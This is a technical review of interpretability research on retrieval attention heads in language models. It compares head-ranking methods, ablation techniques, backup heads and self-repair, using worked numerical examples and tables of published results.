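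The experiments also show some backup between attention layers. Kale and colleagues copied the model's state at the last token from one story into another, which made the model look up the same person's location among the new story's facts. In Nemotron-H, the outputs of eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly all of this effect, and holding all of that layer's heads at their original outputs eliminated it. In a model they call Nano, holding all the heads of the main attention layer at their original outputs left 36% to 39% of the effect, because another attention layer nine layers later could use the same information. The later layer's heads mattered more when the information reaching it from earlier layers was weaker.

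### Hybrids built around chosen heads

The retrained hybrids in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation* also show what recurrent layers can contribute. The Llama hybrid with ten of the original's 512 attention heads, about 2%, reached 95% of the original's average on retrieval-heavy tests. A hybrid with ten of the 336 heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 96.4%. Retraining accounts for part of the remaining gap, since a Llama model that kept all 512 heads and went through the same process reached 98.2%. With no attention heads, the Llama hybrid reached only 49.2%, although its knowledge scores were as good as the original's.

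The recurrent heads in these hybrids also contribute to retrieval. Bick and colleagues removed the 492 recurrent heads one at a time from the Llama hybrid with 20 attention heads, and for five of them lookup accuracy fell below 70%. They also built versions with the same 20 attention heads but less recurrent memory. Reducing the memory size from 64 to 8 lowered lookup accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Bick and colleagues trained the recurrent and attention heads to work together, so these losses show how heads share retrieval in the hybrid, not in the original Llama.

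## How the choice of heads changes the curve

The flat curve that Bick and colleagues found for Llamba-8B may be due to their ranking, whose top 50 left out three heads that matter for MMLU. Any gentle curve could likewise mean that the experimenter removed the wrong heads. One check is to rank a single model's heads by different methods and remove the same number from each list.

### Attention from the question to the passage

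Wu and colleagues' retrieval score credits a head only for copying, while the model writes its answer. A head that finds the needle earlier, while the model reads the question, gets nothing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score this earlier step. They place the question after a long text and mark the passage that holds the answer. For each token of the question, they add up the attention a head gives to the whole passage, and then they average over the question:

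$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the relevant passage and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the head's attention weight from a question token to a passage token. If the question has four tokens and the head gives the passage 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% of its attention from those tokens respectively, the score is 0.4. It doesn't matter which word in the passage gets the most attention, and the model doesn't need to write an answer. Zhang and colleagues average the score over many questions and call the top heads QRHeads.

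Removing the top 32 QRHeads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads, made it fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the top 32 copying heads hurt its performance much less. The two sets share only eight heads, though we would expect just one by chance.

An experimenter who had only the copying ranking would have seen retrieval largely survive the removal of 32 heads, and might have concluded that retrieval is spread across many heads. Removing more copying heads might not have corrected that conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues counted only 34 to 42 heads in this model that pass Wu and colleagues' threshold, so the 32 probably included most of them.

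Removing the eight shared heads cannot alone explain the collapse, since retrieval largely survived when they were removed along with 24 other copying heads. At least some of the 24 heads that only the question-based ranking selected must be involved. They may link the question to the needle, giving the copying heads the information they need to find the right token. In that case, the gentle curve could correctly indicate that the copying heads have substitutes but still be misleading about retrieval as a whole, which also depends on the earlier linking step.

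The comparison changes two things at once. Zhang and colleagues chose the QRHeads using 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark, but chose the copying heads using needle tests. To separate the effect of the score from that of the data, they also computed the question-based score on needle tests. They didn't report removing the resulting heads, but used each set's attention to search for relevant passages:

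| Heads used for the search | Relevant passages found, Llama-3.1-8B | Relevant passages found, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score, needle tests | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Question-based score, needle tests | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Question-based score, chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The new score accounts for slightly less than half of the total gain in Llama and almost three-quarters in Qwen. But this test favours the question-based score because it uses attention to the relevant passage both to choose the heads and to find the passages.

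The copying and question-based scores disagree more than a change of examples alone would explain. When Zhang and colleagues ranked Llama's heads on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the top 64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads. The copying and question-based top 64 lists share 32. How much this disagreement affects ablation depends on how many heads the experimenter removes. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 QRHeads did much more damage than removing 16 copying heads, but the gap narrowed at 32.

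### What a head adds to the answer

Both of these scores measure where a head attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* introduces a method called LOCOS that also measures what the head writes. It starts with the head's direct contribution to the answer token's score, or logit, from each position $j$ in the prompt:

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\,\big(u_y \cdot W_O v_j\big)$$

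The term $W_O v_j$ is the head's output if it attended only to token $j$, and $u_y$ is the row of the model's final matrix that produces the score for answer token $y$. Their dot product measures how much that output favours the answer, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ scales it. The paper gives the example of two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 but contributes about zero, because its output does not favour "Yuki". The other contributes 1.3 with a weight of only 0.08.

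LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. A head that adds 0.01 from every token in the prompt scores zero, because the needle contributes no more than any other stretch of text. The final score is the average over all correct answer tokens.

The paper tests the ranking on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model must use the meaning of the needle instead of copying a matching phrase. To ablate a head, it replaces the head's query with an average query at every step of the answer. Answers to 800 new prompts are scored by ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words and their order match the expected answer. With no heads ablated, Qwen3-8B scores 0.401.

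| How the heads were ranked | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 throughout. With 50 of its 1,152 heads removed, the model keeps 73% of its score if the heads are chosen by the stronger copying ranking, and none of it if they are chosen by LOCOS. Bick and colleagues' rule would therefore classify the same ability in the same model as redundant under the copying ranking and specialised under LOCOS.

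The heads that LOCOS selects also matter on other long-context tasks. Removing 50 of them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through a long text. Removing random heads changed either score by at most 0.05. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, the benchmark determined whether removing the heads chosen by LOCOS or those chosen by an attention-based ranking lowered scores more.

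Only part of the gain comes from measuring what heads write. The paper also ranked heads by attention alone, while still comparing the needle with the rest of the text. Removing the top 50 heads from this list lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, which closes about half of the gap between the better copying ranking and LOCOS. In Qwen3-32B, LOCOS had a clearer advantage, with a score of 0.077 against 0.346 for the attention ranking. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking did more damage, lowering the score to 0.118 after 20 removals, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Relying on one ranking for every model will therefore sometimes produce a curve that is too gentle.

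One objection to LOCOS is that it is circular, because it selects heads that push towards the answer, and removing those heads should lower the answer's score whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, the paper removes the heads with the most negative scores, which it describes as pushing towards the answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stays near its original level. But a head also gets a negative score if its output from the needle pushes against the answer, and removing such a head should do no harm, so the control only partly answers the objection.

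LOCOS can also miss heads that act through other heads. It measures only the direct effect of a head's output on the answer, so a gather head that prepares summaries for a later layer may score close to zero. A ranking based on the effect of replacing each head's activations shared only two of its top ten heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore treats the LOCOS heads as collectively important rather than individually essential.

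### Pointing at an image and writing about it

The difference between attending to evidence and passing it on also appears in models that take images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* gives a model several images and asks about one of them, such as the one that contains a zebra. Pointer heads are the heads that most reliably attend more to the correct image than to any other when the model reads the word "zebra". To find writer heads, the study trains a small retrieval model on each head's output and tests whether that model can identify the correct image among 1,200.

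The top 100 heads under each criterion share only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model. Ablating heads that meet both criteria does the most consistent damage. The effect of ablating heads that meet only one is harder to distinguish from that of ablating random heads.

Ranking heads by attention alone can stretch out the ablation curve, because the list mixes heads that matter to the model's performance with heads that only attend to the right place. If 40 of the top 100 pointer heads matter and are spread evenly through the list, the experimenter has to remove about 25 heads to eliminate ten that matter.

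"Writing" means something weaker here than in LOCOS. If a trained retrieval model can identify the image from a head's output, that output contains information about the image, but later layers may not use it. This could explain why heads that only write are less consistently important.

### Measuring the loss from each head

A more direct way to rank heads is to disturb each one and measure how much the model's performance drops. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) does this to decide which of Qwen3-1.7B's 448 heads should keep ordinary attention when the rest are converted to linear attention.

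They don't set a head's output to zero. For each prompt, they make a copy with a different value in the needle, such as 7356 instead of 4821. They then run the original prompt but give one head the output it produced for the copy. The head's importance is

$$\frac{m - m_h}{m - m'}$$

where $m$ is the logit margin of the correct value over the false one, $m_h$ is that margin after the swap in head $h$, and $m'$ is the margin on the copy. If the margin is 6 on the original and −6 on the copy, and the swap lowers it to 4.8, the importance is $1.2 / 12 = 0.1$. During this measurement, Tan and colleagues hold all later attention outputs fixed so that later heads can't compensate.

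In a second step, Tan and colleagues look for heads that matter because they feed the heads found in the first step. They score each head by the larger of its two effects and reduce the score if the head matters in only some of their five needle tests. When they choose heads for the hybrid, they average this score with a similar one for general ability.

The ranking was tested by swapping heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, while the model read the prompt. Needle accuracy fell from nearly perfect to a small fraction once about 1% of the heads (four or five) had been swapped. Swapping the same number of randomly chosen heads left it nearly perfect.

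This is one of the steepest curves in the literature, but the swap may exaggerate it. Zeroing a head removes its evidence for the right value, while swapping it also adds evidence for a wrong one. If ten heads each add one unit of evidence for 4821, zeroing five leaves five units for the right answer and none for the wrong one. Swapping five leaves five units for each, so the two answers tie. The collapse therefore shows that a few swapped heads can mislead the model, but not quite that it can't retrieve the answer without them.

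Tan and colleagues classify 29 heads, or 6.5%, as critical for retrieval, but these are probably not enough for retrieval on their own. In hybrids that kept ordinary attention in 25% of the heads, accuracy was 98.7% on tests with a single needle and 38.4% on tests with several similar needles. With 10%, or about 45 heads, accuracy fell to 89.1% and 18.7%. The ranking used to choose heads for the hybrids also reflects general ability, so the 45 may not include all 29. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that either their importance scores or the design and training of the hybrid could explain it.

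### Why interchangeable heads score zero

Ranking heads by removing one at a time gives interchangeable heads the same score as heads that do nothing. A small example shows how much this can distort a curve.

Suppose a model has eight heads and answers 100 prompts correctly. Seventy of the prompts require head A or head B, and either is enough. Another 20 require C, and the last 10 require D. The other four heads, E to H, aren't needed for any prompt. If we remove each head on its own, the model fails 20 prompts without C, 10 without D and none without any of the other six. The ranking begins with C and D, followed by a six-way tie. Suppose we break the tie at random, and A comes third, followed by E to H and then B.

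| Prompts answered after removing | 0 heads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked once: C, D, A, E, F, G, H, B | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Ranked again after each removal: C, D, A, B | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most damaging set of each size | 100 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first curve looks like that of a model with plenty of spare heads, although half of the model's heads do nothing. Remeasuring the remaining heads after each removal helps because the loss from removing B jumps from 0 to 70 once A is gone. But remeasuring couldn't have identified A, since six heads were still tied at the third step. If ties are broken at random, the model fails completely after an average of 5⅓ removals with repeated ranking and 6⅔ with a single ranking.

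A search over sets of heads immediately finds the most damaging pair, A and B, because removing both makes the model fail on 70 prompts. A search that always builds on its earlier choices would miss this pair, because it would start with C, the most damaging single head.

Scores taken from the intact model have a different weakness, because they can miss a backup that becomes active only after another head is removed. If A and B both copy the needle in normal operation, both get a high copying score, and LOCOS will also rank both highly if they push directly towards the answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring importance one head at a time understates heads with backups. They hold later attention fixed, so a main head gets full credit even if a later head would normally compensate for its removal. The inactive backup still scores zero because it contributes nothing in the intact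 model.

### What a better search costs

Ranking the heads of Llama-3.1-8B once by single removals takes 1,024 evaluations, each on a full set of prompts. Ranking the remaining heads again after every removal takes 49,975 evaluations to choose the first 50. Testing every set of 32 heads is infeasible because there are roughly $5 \times 10^{60}$ of them. Even Tan and colleagues' method, which tests heads individually, takes a lot of compute in very large models. An approximation can estimate every head's effect from a single backward pass, but Tan and colleagues have not validated it for this purpose.

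Researchers therefore shorten the list first. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Qwen and Gemma models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They compiled a list of 20 heads by testing heads individually. They also ran a greedy search, which removes the head whose loss does the most damage, then repeatedly removes whichever remaining head adds the most damage, up to a total of ten.

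The two lists shared only three to five heads, yet Kadir and colleagues describe them as equally damaging. This could mean that each model has several sets of heads whose loss disrupts retrieval. But the greedy search stops at ten heads, so the lists could share at most ten. The selection criteria also differed. The list of 20 depended on swapping outputs between prompts and excluded heads that did more harm on control tasks.

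The greedy search only partly fixes the blind spot because it considers only the 30 heads that did the most damage when removed alone, which limits it to at most 255 evaluations. A head with a perfect substitute is unlikely to be among those 30, so the search may never remove both.

Inserting a head's output into another prompt can reveal an effect that removing it does not. In Gemma-4-E4B, Kadir and colleagues took the outputs of five selected heads from a prompt that asked for the address or domain name and inserted them into one that asked for the website's category. On average, this made the address or domain name about 28 times as likely, while inserting the outputs of random heads made it less likely. Replacing the five heads' outputs in the original prompt had no measurable effect. This is consistent with other heads serving as backups, but the model already gave its answer a probability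 close to 1, so a moderate loss of evidence would barely have changed that probability even without such backups.

### When the search finds the weakest point

A search for the most damaging set has the opposite bias, because it removes a head together with its backups, which makes a redundant circuit look fragile. In the eight-head model, removing A and B makes the model fail on 70 more prompts, although each is a perfect backup for the other. The average across all 28 possible pairs is 10 prompts, and 14 of the pairs cause no new failures when removed. The most damaging pair shows how few heads an experimenter needs to remove to break most of the model's retrieval, but not whether removing only one of them would do any harm.

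The results for QRHeads and LOCOS leave the same question open, though neither method searches for the most damaging set. When retrieval collapses after 32 or 50 heads are removed, the rest of the model can't replace the whole group, but some heads in the group may be able to replace others. HydraHead's group of four or five heads can contain fewer such backups.

Restoring the removed heads one at a time would reveal any such spares. In the eight-head model, restoring either A or B alone would recover all 70 of their prompts.

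A search can also select heads whose measured effect is only noise. Suppose none of 1,024 heads has any effect, but each measured loss has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest measured loss will still be about 3.2 points on average. Searching over sets of heads makes this worse because there are many more candidates. The damage should therefore be measured on new prompts, as in the LOCOS experiments.

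## Backup heads and compensation after ablation

When a model still retrieves after losing an attention head, the remaining heads may already have been supplying more evidence than it needed, or some of them may have changed what they do because the head was gone. Accuracy can be the same in both cases.

### Heads that already share the work

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how attention heads share work in a small transformer with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and eight heads in the second layer. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels were random in every input, so the model could only succeed by copying the right one from the prompt, as an induction head does.

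The trained model that Singh and colleagues studied was right 99.99% of the time. Removing any head in the second layer except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1% according to one passage of the paper, and to around 98% according to another. When they switched off every head in that layer but one, the strongest head alone also reached about 98%, and some of the others did well too.

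Removing one head tests whether the model needs it when the other seven are present, while keeping only that head tests whether it can do the job alone. The strongest head here can nearly do the job alone, but the model hardly needs it, so an experimenter who only removed heads might have dismissed it as unimportant. With the ten additive heads and prompts that need 6.5 units, removing one head changes nothing, but one head alone answers no prompts. Five interchangeable heads, by contrast, would score 100% on both tests.

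The other seven heads work in parallel with the missing head, so its loss cannot have changed their behaviour, and this model has no later layer that could respond. The heads therefore already shared the work before the ablation.

The task is also easy. The model only has to rank the right label above one rival, while a model searching a long text has to rule out far more candidates, so a head that is sufficient for this task might not be sufficient for that search. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with a single active head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but more slowly. They suggest that the extra heads speed up learning even though the finished network doesn't need them, so the overlap isn't necessarily a backup against losing a head.

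Larger models can also lose some of their strongest induction heads and keep most of their induction ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing five induction heads reduced this ability by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model, with the smallest loss in GPT-2-large. These models have layers after the removed heads, so the small losses could mean that other heads were already doing the same work, that they changed in response, or both.

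The idea that transformers can work without many of their heads goes back to 2019. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little, and that Voita and colleagues trained models to switch off unneeded heads. Neither result shows that retrieval heads are expendable. If they make up 5% of a model's heads, most heads can be expendable even though every retrieval head is essential.

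### Direct effect and self-repair

To detect a change in behaviour, an experimenter has to compare what a head contributed with what the model lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a head's contribution its direct effect. This is the amount that its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring anything that later layers do with that output. If nothing later in the model reacted to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect that the ablation removed. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

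$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

In one example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$ logits, or 60% of the head's contribution.

When heads are additive, self-repair is zero, because removing a head lowers the logit by exactly what that head contributed. Self-repair can also be negative. If removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowered the logit by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, because later components that relied on the head worked less well without it. The measure gives only the net result, so a removal that causes 0.3 logits of repair and 0.3 of further damage scores zero.

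Direct effects, like the LOCOS score, show little about heads that act mainly through other heads. If ablating a gather head removed the summaries that a later head reads, the resulting loss would count almost entirely as negative self-repair, even if a second gather head had replaced some of them.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues described the best-known backup heads in 2022, in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Gong and colleagues have since measured how these heads respond when the three main heads are ablated. In the intact model, the eight backups already contributed 0.57 logits directly to Mary's lead over John. Without the main heads, their direct contribution roughly tripled, to 1.68 logits.

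Gong and colleagues checked that this increase mattered by removing the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, so other parts of the network must have offset the rest. The backups' contribution also rose gradually as more of the main heads were removed.

Removing one head at a time from an intact model can miss backup heads. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40%. The ranking's success therefore depends on which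 heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

The method requires the experimenter to know the main heads in advance, and its results are weaker outside this circuit. In tests on several kinds of heads, the average rank correlation between its ranking and measured repair was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used it to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The heads it selected did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

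### Compensation on other text

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation between whole layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed.

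The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Compensation can therefore develop even when no components are switched off during training. But the prompts tested facts stored in the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that layers can replace one another in retrieval from a prompt.

Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text instead of selected prompts and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, replaced each head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text, and ran similar tests on other models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the models compensated for the ablation, but usually only in part.

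The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore hide some prompts where the head is essential and others where it does harm.

Rushing and Nanda also remark, as an anecdotal observation, that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. This would matter for retrieval, which can depend on both. The observation is compatible with the small losses in GPT-2-large, because other induction heads may have shared the work without changing their behaviour.

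### Where the repair comes from

Part of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so this normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head leads to an amplification of 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. This is almost the same result as in Rushing and Nanda's example, although no other component has changed its output to compensate.

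Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Normalisation can't correct a wrong answer, because it scales all tokens' scores together and leaves their order essentially unchanged. It also has less influence on one token's lead over another. In GPT-2, for example, increasing Mary's lead of 2.57 logits by 2% would add only 0.05. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backup heads' measured effect still grew about 80% as much.

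Other repair comes from components that normally suppress the correct answer. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the correct token, and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the token loses only 0.3 logits and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one late head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

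In this kind of repair, the neuron only stops suppressing the answer, and it can restore no more than it was subtracting. It does not retrieve the answer from the prompt, so even strong self-repair of this kind after one head is ablated is not evidence that another head can retrieve the same information.

Rushing and Nanda also speculate about a more active form of backup. An earlier component might signal that a task needs doing, and the first capable head that reads the signal might do the task and remove the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head can do the task. In support, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, and the backup heads started copying names.

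Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength $\lambda$ of that signal from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither verdict, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They describe the contribution of another component $r$ as a straight line:

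$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component adds more to the correct verdict as the main signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes. On this view, the components always respond to the main signal's strength, and ablation only reveals that response.

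This may explain how compensation works, but it doesn't settle whether a circuit is redundant. A backup head that goes from 0.57 to 1.68 logits and a neuron that goes from −0.7 to 0 could both follow a straight line, but only the head would be supplying the right name after the main heads were gone. A component counts as a substitute only if it provides the missing information, whether it responds gradually or suddenly.

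### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair for retrieval heads. They adapted Wu and colleagues' retrieval score to the Mary and John task and separated the repair into its sources. When they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to produce contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing it less. The remaining attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, and final normalisation contributed the rest.

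Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They removed or weakened heads until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. Removing the same number of heads from each would not have been a fair comparison, because the top ten heads contribute more in some of these models than in others. The researchers repeated the test while holding the main backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond.

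| Pythia model | Contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the correct name's lead | Fall with backup heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, and their lead even grew slightly. The two largest compensated for only about a third of it. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that these retrieval heads don't matter in the smaller models, even though they contributed about as much there before ablation as in the larger ones.

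The source of the compensation also varied between models. In the 410M model, most of it came from weaker suppression. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost none did, and other attention heads made up for the loss. From 2.8B upwards, no single source contributed more than 0.17 logits.

The larger models still have backup heads. In the 12B model, holding 34 of them fixed lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.30 logits, although the net increase from attention heads had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel out. Heads may therefore have responded to an ablation even when their combined effect did little to restore the answer.

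These results come from one training run per model size and template sentences in which the model chooses between two names. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second model family, OPT, when they damaged retrieval heads by storing the heads' weights at low precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. If the same holds for long prompts, GPT-2's backup heads are a poor guide to how well larger models can replace their retrieval heads.

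### Masking the heads active at each token

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* tests compensation directly by masking heads that retrieved a token in a normal run, then having the model try to generate that token again. In Llama-3.1-8B, some other heads then started to retrieve, but with 20 heads masked, the model could no longer reproduce the random identifier.

There is good evidence that the retrieval heads are irreplaceable as a group. The researchers chose which heads to mask based on the normal run, so any backup head that activates only after masking was left intact and could have compensated. Masking 20 heads usually removed every active one, and the roughly one thousand others could not retrieve the identifier.

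The study's own comparison with a fixed ranking suggests, however, that the active heads can partly cover for one another. Judging by the published similarity scores, only about eight or nine of the 13 heads active at a typical token were among the top 20 of the fixed ranking. Masking 13 heads from that ranking therefore left at least four active heads in place. The model then failed at only some combinations of text length and needle position, so a minority of the active heads was often enough to retrieve the needle.

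The result follows partly from how the researchers choose heads. They pick heads that are attending to the right token at that moment, so masking them will almost inevitably disrupt retrieval of that token more than masking heads that retrieve well on average. But this choice doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls to zero, because accuracy would have survived if later layers didn't use what the heads wrote, or if other heads could have replaced it. Masking a random half of the active heads would be a better test of redundancy within the group.

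The count of newly active heads is harder to interpret. A head counts only if the model produces the token that head attends to, so the measure misses compensation that was too weak to preserve the answer. The study reports that the count often fell to zero late in an answer, which is why it uses the highest count at any one token.

A head can also become "active" without any change in its attention. Suppose the identifier contains a 7 followed by a c, and a head attends to the c while the model produces the 7. If masking other heads makes the model skip the 7 and produce the c, that head now counts as active because it attends to the token the model produces.

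The study avoids this dependence on the output in a second experiment, which uses questions that require combining several facts and scores heads by how much of their attention goes to the relevant facts, whatever the model writes. Masking the heads active at each token again did more damage than masking heads from a fixed ranking. This makes it less likely that the main result depends on the copying score, but the researchers still choose heads by their activity at that moment.

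Accuracy also requires the complete identifier, so it can miss partial repair. The correct token's lead over other tokens at each step would be more sensitive. An experimenter could mask a few active heads and then hold the newly active ones at their outputs from the normal run, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2. If the lead fell further, the new heads had been compensating, but too weakly to keep the answer correct. If it didn't, their change in attention had no effect on the output.

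## Damage caused by the ablation itself, and the controls for it

When later layers compensate for an ablated head, the head looks less important than it was. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance. A model may fail a task after losing a head that played no part in it, because removing the head disturbed later layers that the task depends on.

### How a removal does harm of its own

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion means that later layers no longer receive the head's information about the current prompt. Spoofing means that the replacement also acts as information. It may resemble the head's output on a different prompt, so that the model answers as if it had been given that prompt. Or it may fit no prompt, so that later layers receive a combination of inputs that never occurred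 in training. An experimenter who wants to know what a head contributes is interested only in deletion.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a specific value, and that replacement can itself harm the model. Suppose a head wrote a large, nearly identical vector on every prompt during training, and later layers adapted to it as if it were a constant. Setting the head's output to zero removes that vector, which may make the model worse at everything, including tasks for which the head found no information.

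*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal states outside their natural range. It classifies the shift as harmless if later layers treat the altered state as they would a natural one, and as "pernicious" if it triggers behaviour that natural states wouldn't.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

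Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$. Experimenters commonly replace it with one of four values:

- **Zero ablation:** $0$.
- **Mean ablation:** $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$, the head's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation:** $a(X')$, the head's output on another prompt drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation:** the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

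$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference.

None of these values depends on the current prompt, so all four methods delete the same information. Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, conclude that any damage beyond that of the optimal constant is spoofing. By definition, no other constant does less damage on average. Drawing the replacement at random can't do less either, because its average damage is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the optimal one.

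For example, suppose a head writes 9 units in some direction on every prompt, and another 5 units on the one prompt in five where it retrieves something. Its output is 9 on 80% of prompts and 14 on 20%, with a mean of 10. Suppose also that the right answer's lead shrinks by one unit for each unit the replacement is above or below the normal output, and that the model still answers correctly if the lead shrinks by up to 2 units.

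| Ablation | Replacement | Average loss | Prompts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| Mean | 10 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Resample | 9 or 14, at random | 1.6 | 32% |
| Optimal | 9 | 1.0 | 20% |

Zeroing the head makes it look essential for every prompt, although it retrieves on only a fifth of them. Nine of the ten units lost come from removing the constant part of the head's output. Resampling does the same average damage as mean ablation here, but it makes more prompts fail because it sometimes inserts a retrieval signal into prompts with nothing to retrieve.

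Li and Janson measured the same differences in GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Most components probably matter little for this task, so the median reflects them more than the heads that write the name. For these components, though, spoofing accounted for nearly all of the damage from zero ablation.

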